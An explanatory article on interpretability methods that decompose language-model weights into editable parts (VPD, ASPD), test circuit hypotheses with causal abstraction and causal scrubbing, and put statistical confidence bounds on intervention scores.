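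Some activation methods do model the computation. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that the transcoder has its own weights and a different structure from the layer. A researcher who knows what one of its latents does therefore still doesn't know which of the model's weights to change.

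Parameter decomposition splits a model's own weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the aim with a hypothetical model that stores the fact that the sky is blue in one part of its weights, possibly spread over several layers. Removing that part should change the output only when the model uses the fact. The paper's method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), and its successor SPD, from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), worked mainly on toy networks. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with a third version, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

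### Subcomponents and causal importance

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Given an input $x$, subcomponent $c$ computes the scalar $V_c \cdot x$ and outputs that multiple of $U_c$. ROME's update and the simplest low-rank adapter have the same form, but they are added to the matrix, while the subcomponents are parts of it. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the parts sum exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

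A matrix can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. The two-dimensional identity matrix, for example, is the sum of a part that handles $(1,0)$ and a part that handles $(0,1)$, but also of a part for $(1,1)$ and a part for $(1,-1)$. If every input lies along $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the first split needs only one part for each input, while the second needs both. VPD favours splits like the first, where few parts matter on any one input.

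To decide which parts matter, VPD trains a second network that reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The importance limits how much of the subcomponent an ablation may remove. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and runs the model with the altered weights. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 may stay, disappear or be left at any strength in between, depending on $r_c$. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

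The main part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the altered model, which is zero when they agree. A second part penalises total importance, to keep the number of necessary subcomponents low. A third adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that are often important. Without it, one subcomponent could do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when $V_c \cdot x$ is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions.

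Their language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which 28 million lie outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were ever noticeably important. Processing a token required 205 subcomponents on average. They did not decompose the embeddings, so the method would miss any knowledge stored there. Suslik and colleagues suspect that the embeddings store considerable knowledge about some concepts.

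The important subcomponents don't account for everything the model does. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those with an importance above zero, the loss on predicting text rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

The parts also depend on the random seed. Between two decompositions with different seeds, the best-matching read directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and the write directions 0.48, compared with 0.13 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, a researcher can still test what a subcomponent does, but has less reason to call it one of the model's own units.

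### Why parts must be removable in any combination

Most tests of a circuit remove everything outside it at once. Marks and colleagues' faithfulness score, for example, sets all outside nodes to their average values simultaneously. Such tests can miss parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part raises a token's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unimportant, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3. VPD has to treat both as important.

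Bushnaq and colleagues argue for this stricter rule by imagining a deliberately useless decomposition. It has a separate part for each training input, which gives the model's exact output on that input and is marked as important only there. One more part, which is never important, makes the parts add up to the original weights. Each output comes from a single part, but the result is only a lookup table. Anyone could build it from the model's outputs without examining the weights, and it would not work on new inputs.

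A network with one weight shows how the rule excludes such a table. Suppose the weight is 3, so the output is $3x$, and there are two training inputs.

| Parts kept on the first input | Effective weight | Output correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Part for input 1 (3) | 3 | Yes |
| All three parts (3, 3 and −3) | 3 | Yes |
| Parts for inputs 1 and 2 (3 and 3) | 6 | No |

A decomposition that was really a lookup table would pass if researchers tested only the important part alone and the full set of parts. It would fail if they kept an unimportant part and removed the part that balances it. Editing raises the same problem, because an editor usually removes a few parts and leaves the rest. With such a decomposition, an edit aimed at one input could change the output on many others.

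There are far too many combinations to test them all. SPD drew the values $r_c$ at random, which checks the average combination but can miss a rare, damaging one. VPD also uses an adversary that adjusts the values by gradient ascent to make the predictions as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without the adversary, such a search could make the model's predictions worse than random.

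After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Searching for the subcomponents needed for this prediction by removing all the others together gave a circuit of only 14. The circuit predicted the bracket correctly in that test, but failed completely when an adversary chose how much of each subcomponent outside the circuit to leave in. A search that included an adversary produced a far larger circuit.

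Two of the 14 still had large effects in the full model. Ablating one lowered the bracket's probability to 0.158, ablating the other to 0.243, and ablating both to 0.046. The small circuit contained real causes but left out much of the computation. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the method, says that results like this cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random ablations or remove everything at once.

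However, the decomposition itself is only partly robust. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens could diverge by at most 10.8. Some ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts therefore leave the model confidently wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring full robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, which would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. To prevent this, they make the adversary use the same values for every text in a batch, so it has to look for faults that affect many inputs.

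But the figure of 40.2 comes from a test that already had this restriction, with 128 texts in the batch, so it is hard to attribute entirely to noise on individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would like more robustness but don't know how much is enough. They suggest asking whether the decomposition withstands the edits someone would realistically make. An editor who removes a few parts with a shared meaning is unlikely to choose the adversary's combination by accident, but would still have to check each edit.

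Another possible weakness is that the method looks for parts that matter on few tokens. In the comments on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reader worried that the circuits most important to understand, such as those behind deception, might be active much of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are often active. Two subcomponents that make tokens attend to the text just before them are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. But the researcher agreed that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token.

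### Rewriting an emoticon by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also used a subcomponent to edit the model's weights. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would lead to "o". They could not link the two characters everywhere, because colons have many other uses. In one feed-forward matrix, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon but very little to the same character elsewhere.

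They chose one of the six and kept its read direction $V$, but replaced its write direction $U$. The new one came from $u_o$, the vector that the model's output layer uses to score the token "o":

$$W' = W - \left(U + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right)V^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. The subtraction replaces the old subcomponent with one that writes $-\alpha\,u_o/\lVert u_o\rVert$ for each unit it reads. The edit needs the minus sign because $V \cdot x$ happens to be negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel and the score of "o" rises.

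For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon without changing the surrounding predictions. They measured off-target effects both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on all tokens in the dataset where the subcomponent was unimportant.

Adapters trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the nearby tokens, which resembled their training data, but worse on the whole dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. They think the method could be useful when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand the edit. They also note that this was the first edit they tried, and that a layer between the edited matrix and the output may cause some of the off-target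 effects.

The comparison also depends on the subcomponent because the adapters' training examples and the test of success both used tokens on which it was important. If the subcomponent misses some emoticons, the scores would not show this. Hand-labelled emoticons would make a fairer test.

The edit mainly supports the proposed meaning of the read direction. The researchers predicted that whatever they attached to this direction would appear after emoticons and rarely elsewhere, and they were largely right. The edit provides little evidence about what the subcomponent originally wrote, because they replaced its write direction. It also does not show that the model relied on this subcomponent to complete emoticons, especially since the same matrix contains five similar ones. Ablating all six would test that.

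### Recovering only the parts behind one behaviour

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes a version that searches only for the parts involved in processing chosen inputs, such as two lines of Python code.

Running VPD on those lines alone would not be enough. Suppose every target activation lies along $(1,0)$. A part that reads $(1,0)$ and one that reads $(1,5)$ then behave identically on the target inputs. On other text, where the second coordinate is not zero, the part that reads $(1,5)$ can respond strongly, and removing it could do a lot of damage.

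Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also train on ordinary text, where a catch-all part containing the rest of each weight matrix stays switched on. On the target inputs, an adversary may remove any amount of this part, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without relying on it. The penalty on importance applies to both kinds of text, which discourages subcomponents from responding where they are not needed.

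They tested this on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The targets were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. Ablating the numpy group stopped the model from completing the numpy line but not the pandas line, and ablating the pandas group did the reverse. On other text, predictions barely changed, with divergences below 0.01. When they ran the decomposition on the two lines alone, every subcomponent it found had heavy side effects.

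They then tried to exchange the two completions by swapping the write directions of the numpy and pandas subcomponents in each of two pairs. They adjusted the swapped directions for strength and left the read directions in place. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in longer pieces of code. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts.

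This is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit. Both halves of each subcomponent contributed to the prediction, since one had to recognise the library and the other had to produce its abbreviation. The decomposition's training tests removing parts, not recombining them, so it did not guarantee that the edit would work. These were also the only two pairs the researchers tried. But the task is easy, and they expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

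They also applied the method to a broader target, CSS (style-sheet) code, in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and ablating it harmed the model's performance only on CSS.

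The method still has trouble when a model has two mechanisms for the same job. The penalty on importance favours keeping one and moving the other into the catch-all part, where an editor would miss it. An attempt to erase a fact would then fail because a second copy would remain. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two redundant ways and confirmed that their method missed many of the parts involved. To look for the problem in language models, they compared the effect of ablating a subcomponent in the full model with its effect when only the recovered parts were running. If the ablation matters only in the second case, something in the catch-all part is probably compensating in the full model. They found no sign of this for numpy and pandas, but some for CSS.

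### Tying each subcomponent to an activation feature

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduced Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), a different way to choose among the many possible splits of the weights. ASPD uses activation features to guide the split, so that each subcomponent is paired with a feature it reads or writes.

They define this link by intervention. If the features lie after the weight matrix, the write effect of subcomponent $c$ on feature $i$ is the change in the feature when someone removes the subcomponent:

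$$A^{\text{write}}_{i,c} = a_i - a_i(\text{subcomponent } c \text{ removed})$$

If the features lie before the matrix, the read effect is the change in how much the model uses the subcomponent when someone removes the feature:

$$A^{\text{read}}_{i,c} = g_c - g_c(\text{feature } i \text{ removed})$$

Ideally, each subcomponent would have large effects on only a few features. But their largest experiments have 36,864 of each, which makes about 1.4 billion pairs, and training would have to measure the subcomponent's effect on the feature in every pair at every step.

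ASPD replaces these measurements with a shared encoder. The encoder turns an activation $r$ from the model's residual stream into a list of latents, most of them zero, as in an SAE. Each latent has two jobs. It helps a decoder to rebuild $r$, and it switches one subcomponent on or off. With $s_c = 1$ when latent $c$ is active and $0$ otherwise, the two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}} = \Big\lVert Wx - \sum_c s_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c \Big\rVert^2$$

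The first encourages the latents to represent what is in the activation, and the second trains the active subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. VPD learns mostly from the model's final predictions, so in a deep model its training signal must pass back through many layers. ASPD's signal comes from the matrix under study, which made it practical to use on Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

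The shared encoder guarantees that a subcomponent and its latent are active on the same tokens, but not that the subcomponent's output is related to what the latent represents. Cao and colleagues tested for this relation using a separate SAE trained on the matrix's output. They paired each subcomponent with that SAE's latent it was estimated to affect most, then had a language model rate the similarity of the texts that activated the two on a scale from 1 to 3. On Qwen, matched pairs scored higher than random pairs by 0.61 points for ASPD and 0.17 for VPD. On Gemma-2-2B, the differences were 0.30 and −0.02.

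### How well edits stay on target

For an editing test, Cao and colleagues targeted one latent, or a set of up to 50, from the same separate SAEs. They used a gradient estimate to find the subcomponents with the most effect on the targets. They subtracted those subcomponents from the weight matrix and measured what share of the resulting change in all the latents fell on the targets, then divided this share by the share from removing the same number of random subcomponents. A ratio of 1 means that removing the chosen subcomponents was no more selective than removing random ones.

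| Model | Targets | Ratio to random edit: ASPD | Ratio to random edit: VPD | Share of change on targets: ASPD | Share of change on targets: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | One | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 small | Several | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | One | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Several | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | One | 6.7 | 0.9 | 5.3% | 2.0% |
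| Qwen-3-8B | Several | 11.1 | 0.8 | 4.4% | 1.7% |

ASPD's edits were clearly better aimed than random ones, unlike VPD's. But even on Qwen, about 95% of the change caused by an ASPD edit fell on latents other than the target. The remaining 5% is a large share for one latent among tens of thousands, but the edit is still far from changing only a single feature.

The ratios also exaggerate the gap between the methods, because each method has its own random baseline. The Qwen figures for one target imply that about 0.8% of the change from a random edit fell on the target with ASPD and about 2.2% with VPD. Before dividing by these baselines, ASPD's share was about 2.7 times VPD's, whereas its ratio was more than seven times VPD's. Cao and colleagues prefer the ratio because the share alone can depend on how strong the removed subcomponents are.

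During training, an ASPD subcomponent contributes only when its latent is active, but the test subtracts $u_c v_c^{\top}$ from the matrix, which changes the output on every token where $v_c \cdot x$ is not zero, even when the latent is inactive. ASPD also has no loss that makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. The edit may therefore subtract something that was not a separate part of the matrix, which could explain some of the change in other latents.

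Finally, the test measures latents at the output of the edited matrix, before any later layer has acted. It shows how precisely an edit changes that output, but not how it changes the text the model writes.

### The indirect-object circuit in terms of weights

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced this behaviour to several groups of attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Their work did not identify the computations inside these heads.

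ASPD split all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents. In one S-inhibition head, number 6 in layer 8, the final "to" attends to the second "John". An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one, and a different weight matrix produces each. If a query subcomponent $q$ is active on the current token $x$ and a key subcomponent $k$ on an earlier token $x'$, the pair adds

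$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,(v_q \cdot x)\,(v_k \cdot x')\,(u_q \cdot u_k)$$

to the attention score, where $d$ is the size of the head. The pair has an effect only when both subcomponents read something and their write directions overlap.

For the link from "to" to "John", one of the strongest pairs was query subcomponent 14, which is active on prepositions, and key subcomponent 101, which is active on names and pronouns, and more strongly when they are repeated. Cao and colleagues checked this with lists and short passages in which names and ordinary nouns recurred. Value subcomponent 101, which shares an on–off switch with key subcomponent 101, responded more to repetition in names than in nouns. It also received strong input from two earlier heads, one that detects duplicates and one that detects repeated sequences.

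They then removed the pair from the query and key matrices. Attention from "to" to the second "John" fell substantially, as they had predicted from the two subcomponents' meanings. This result ties part of a known circuit to particular pieces of the weights, and it comes from actually editing the weights rather than estimating the effect of an edit.

The result is narrower than the circuit's name suggests. The experiment measured one head's attention pattern on one prompt, not whether the model became more likely to answer "John". The pair was chosen for its large contribution to that pattern, so a drop was likely. Removing another active pair of similar strength would show how specific the effect is, and testing other names would show whether the proposed meanings hold. The decomposition was also coarse in places. In the name-mover head, it had broad subcomponents for names and women but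 none for "Mary".

### Whether surviving removal makes parts faithful

The two groups disagree about what makes a decomposition trustworthy. Bushnaq and colleagues consider parts faithful only if the unimportant ones can be removed in any combination without changing the output. ASPD drops that objective. Its parts have to reproduce the matrix's output when the right ones are active, but its training doesn't test what happens when some of the others are partly active.

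Cao and colleagues based this choice on experiments in which they added or removed the objective. The table shows two of their measures for each model. The first is how often a language model picks out the only one of five texts that does not activate a subcomponent. Guessing gives 0.20. The second is the editing ratio for one target. The transcoder is their own version, which they treat as a form of parameter decomposition, and "VPD with local loss" is VPD with ASPD's internal loss added.

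| Method | Intruder score: GPT-2 | Intruder score: Gemma | Intruder score: Qwen | Editing ratio: GPT-2 | Editing ratio: Gemma | Editing ratio: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Transcoder with removal objective | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| The same without removal objective | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

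The objective clearly harmed the transcoder. Its effect on VPD was mixed. Removing it made the parts slightly easier to interpret in the two larger models but harder in GPT-2, and lowered the editing ratio in all three. Cao and colleagues applied only the random form of the objective to the transcoder, because the adversarial form would have required a different design, and they did not try the objective on ASPD. They still think it may be useful, since it favours parts that people can edit independently and discourages splitting one feature into many.

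Cao and colleagues also trained VPD outside its original setting. Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all the attention and feed-forward matrices of a small model together. For most of their comparisons, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix from each of three larger models: a feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, another in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B. VPD's intruder scores of 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen suggest that training did not find meaningful parts in those two matrices. This is good evidence that VPD does not yet scale easily, but we can learn little from it about whether robustness to removal is the right goal, because a failed decomposition would edit badly under any definition of faithfulness.

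GPT-2 is a better test, because VPD's intruder score there was 0.37, or 0.53 when the researchers ignored tokens with low importance. VPD's edits were still no better targeted than random ones. However, the researchers judged them by their effect on latents at the matrix's output, which ASPD learns to reproduce. VPD instead learns to preserve the model's final predictions, and Bushnaq and colleagues think some of what is in the activations is noise that the model never uses. A VPD edit could therefore affect predictions precisely but look imprecise by this measure.

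The numpy and pandas edits favour VPD's approach here, since they used adversarial removal in training and precisely changed a model's predictions. But Vigouroux and Sharkey's comparison left out the ordinary text and the catch-all part while keeping the adversary, so it does not show how much the adversary contributed.

A fairer comparison would train ASPD on the four-layer model that VPD has already decomposed. Researchers could then run the same adversarial search on both sets of parts, use each set to make the same edits, such as the emoticon change, and measure the effects on the model's predictions. If ASPD's parts failed the search but allowed edits as precise as VPD's, full robustness would matter less for editing than Bushnaq and colleagues suppose. If ASPD's edits for one kind of text disrupted unrelated text, that would support their view that reproducing the output is not enough.

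## Turning an intervention into a test of a hypothesis

The swap of "np" and "pd" was convincing because Vigouroux and Sharkey knew what it should do before they made it. Most explanations of a network are harder to test. They describe the network as computing some quantity, storing it in one place and using it in another, and it is often unclear which edits would prove them wrong. Two methods derive those edits from the explanation. Causal abstraction predicts how an edit should change the output, while causal scrubbing makes all the edits that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is right.

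### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the first method with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. The right answers alone don't show how it does this. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third:

$$S_1 = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + w$$

These equations are the high-level model. An alignment links its variables to locations in the network, for example $S_1$ to the activations at $L_1$ and $w$ to those at $L_2$.

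An interchange intervention tests the alignment. It is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher runs the network on $(1,2,3)$, but replaces the activations at $L_1$ with the ones that the network produced for $(4,5,6)$. In the high-level model, the same swap sets $S_1$ to 9 and leaves $w$ at 3, so the output should be 12. Other arrangements inside the network would give other answers:

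| What $L_1$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x+y$, which the network adds to $z$ | 12 |
| $x+y$, which the network never uses | 6 |
| Only $x$, with $y$ stored elsewhere | 9 |
| $x+y+z$, which the network outputs directly | 15 |

A probe would read $x+y$ from $L_1$ perfectly in the second case as well as the first.

A single result of 12 could be luck, so Geiger and colleagues require the two models to agree for every pair of inputs, and they require a corresponding test of $L_2$. The 1,000 possible inputs here make a million ordered pairs for each location. Researchers can test all of them on a toy network, but for a language model they sample some of the swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share on which the two models agree.

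Even perfect agreement shows only that $L_1$ supplies the sum to the rest of the network, not that the network has already added $x$ and $y$ there. If $L_1$ held them as two separate numbers, the swap would move both and the output would still be 12.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another when both contain several quantifiers and negations. Their high-level models simplified a tree-shaped logic that works out the relation between matching phrases and combines the results. A classifier built on the language model BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right and partly followed this structure. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3% right and showed no sign of it. The LSTM's failure is not very informative, since a network that gets most answers wrong cannot be following a correct procedure. The BERT result is more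 informative because BERT could have solved the task another way.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. As a post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, researchers have to choose which alignments to test, and if they choose badly, they may miss a structure that exists.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent under it. If $L_1$ matters only through $x+y$, then on the input $(1,2,3)$ its activations could come from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as $(3,0,8)$. Those at $L_2$ could come from any input that ends in 3, such as $(7,7,3)$. Activations that are not part of the hypothesis could come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements in the same run, and if the hypothesis is correct, the output should still be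 6.

In a deeper network, the procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

1. For each component that the hypothesis calls relevant, it draws a random input that agrees with the current one on the quantity the component supposedly represents.
2. It repeats this for the components that feed into that one, with fresh draws.
3. For the remaining components, it draws an input without any restriction.

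The score compares the scrubbed model's loss with the normal loss and with the loss when someone shuffles the correct labels:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains why the method replaces activations with those from other inputs, known as resampling, instead of with zeros or averages. Suppose a model normally relies on modules 1 and 2, but learned in training to use module 3 whenever module 2 is switched off. Setting module 2's output to zero then does little harm, so module 2 looks irrelevant. Replacing that output with the one module 2 produces on another input does not trigger the backup, and performance falls. More generally, the appendix argues that people who say a module doesn't matter usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the current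 input. Resampling removes that information but keeps the values within their usual range.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The first claim specified which three attention heads pass the answer to the output and what each checks. Two other claims described where those heads get their information. Testing the first claim with one of these recovered 88% of performance, testing it with the other recovered 84%, and testing all three together recovered 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, and the full hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A vague hypothesis can therefore score higher than a detailed one that is closer to a full explanation.

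The second case was induction, in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. When the researchers expanded the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and to include several other routes for information, it recovered 86%. The low first score showed that a widely accepted explanation left out much of the mechanism.

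Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. It cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It may also score an explanation too highly when the explanation omits a component that suppresses the behaviour, because scrambling that component can strengthen the behaviour on the inputs under study.

The scores are also hard to interpret. According to the appendix, the percentage means little as a fraction, and one member of the team later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to read the numbers. Another wrote that the low scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Someone pointed out in reply that the method had since supported explanations of some very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

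### Which of the two is stricter

Neither method is stricter in every case. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave everything in the high-level model unchanged, so a hypothesis that permits no swaps cannot fail. One example is the false claim that $L_1$ and $L_2$ each hold all three numbers and that the output is the sum of the three at $L_1$. No two different inputs agree on all three numbers, so there is nothing to swap and the claim gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention that takes $L_1$ from $(4,5,6)$ shows that the claim is false, because the output should then be 15 but the network gives 12.

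Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of what a location holds when several components read it. Suppose $L_1$ stores $x$ and $y$ separately, one later unit reads $x$, another reads $y$, and the hypothesis is that both units receive only the sum. Swapping $L_1$ as a whole still gives 12, as predicted. Causal scrubbing can give each unit its own version of $L_1$, one from $(3,0,8)$ and the other from $(0,3,1)$. Both inputs have the right sum, $x+y=3$, but the first unit now reads $x=3$ and the second reads $y=3$, so the output is 9 instead of 6. An interchange test could find the same fault, but only if someone thought to swap the two units separately.

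Scrubbing also replaces the activations that a hypothesis leaves out, whereas Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions let the network compute them as usual. Scrubbing is therefore better at showing that an explanation is incomplete, and interchange interventions are better at showing that the proposed computation is wrong.

### How certain a score is

Both methods produce an average over a sample of swaps, and another sample would give a slightly different average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats this as an ordinary problem of estimation. The first step is to write down what the average is supposed to estimate:

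$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[\,Y(X,I)\,\big]$$

$X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. The score might be 1 when the network and the high-level model agree, or the share of normal behaviour that a patch restores.

If the researcher fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

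$$\hat\theta \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the score averages 0.92 over 400 interventions. For a 95% interval, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the margin is $\sqrt{3.689/800} \approx 0.068$, so the true average could be from about 0.85 to 0.99. A claim that it exceeds 0.9 would be premature. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 runs. The formula also assumes independent runs, so 400 interventions on the same 20 prompts provide less information than 400 independent ones.

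### Looking at the results while the test runs

Researchers rarely fix $n$ in advance. They check the score after 100 runs, then after 200, and may stop when it looks good. Each check is another chance to get a favourable result by luck, so the 95% guarantee for a fixed $n$ no longer holds. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each $n$, that all contain $\theta$ simultaneously with probability at least 95%. A researcher can therefore check the score after every run and stop at any point without losing the guarantee.

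The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, with

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

in place of $\delta$. These shares add up to $\delta$. At 400 runs, the margin grows from 0.068 to 0.14, which is the price of being free to look.

A second version is often much narrower because it takes account of how much the scores vary. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will differ from $m$. After $n$ runs the gambler has

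$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

where the gambler chooses each stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score $Y_t$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The interval therefore drops every $m$ whose gambler has reached 20. With $m = 0.5$, a constant stake of 0.5 and scores that all equal 1, the money grows by a quarter with each run and passes 20 on the fourteenth, which rules out 0.5.

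Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if each score gets a weight that corrects for how often the researcher sampled that kind of intervention. Suppose 10% of the interventions in $\Pi$ always score 0 and the rest always score 1, so $\theta$ is 0.9. A researcher looking for failures might draw those that score 0 55% of the time, which gives an unweighted average of 0.45. Those that score 1 make up 90% of $\Pi$ but only 45% of the sample, so each of their scores gets a weight of 2, and the weighted average is 0.9.

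### Results on digits and on a GPT-2 circuit

Asiaee first tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each version kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To compare each version with the original, Asiaee took pairs of images, swapped each retained unit's activation between the two images with probability $p$, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

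The results depended heavily on $p$. The version that kept the 256 units with the most variable activations agreed with the original on 99.0% of trials at $p = 0.1$, but on only 68.9% at $p = 0.5$. None of the twelve simplified networks came close to 90% at $p = 0.5$. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the author states which interventions it averages over. The choice of score also mattered at $p = 0.5$. In one comparison, fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.578 with a measure based on the full output probabilities, and the two intervals did not overlap.

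Asiaee also evaluated parts of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which the model uses to answer "Mary" after "John gave a drink to". Each run restored a set of attention heads to their normal activations while the model processed a corrupted prompt. The score was the fraction of the model's normal preference for the right name that the restored heads recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1.

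| Heads restored | Average recovery | Runs needed to establish at least 0.95, by betting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 357 |

After 2,000 runs, the margins were about 0.005 with the betting method and 0.070 with the simpler method, which could not establish 0.95 for any of the circuits. The high recovery is well supported, but it is little evidence about most of the circuit. The three heads in the smallest set are name movers, which copy the answer to the output near the end of the computation. Their normal activations already contain the results of earlier steps, so restoring them would restore the answer even if the explanation of those steps were wrong.

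Asiaee makes the same distinction in general terms. The intervals indicate how well a researcher has estimated a chosen quantity, but not whether that quantity captures the network's mechanism. Better statistics cannot correct for an intervention that tests the wrong thing.

### Testing thousands of latents

An interval for one latent assumes that the researcher chose the latent beforehand. If someone instead tests all 16,384 latents of an SAE at the 5% level and none of them has any effect, about 819 will still pass ($0.05 \times 16{,}384 = 819.2$). If 100 of the latents do have an effect and the test detects 80 of them, about 814 inert latents will also pass, so 91% of the discoveries will be false.

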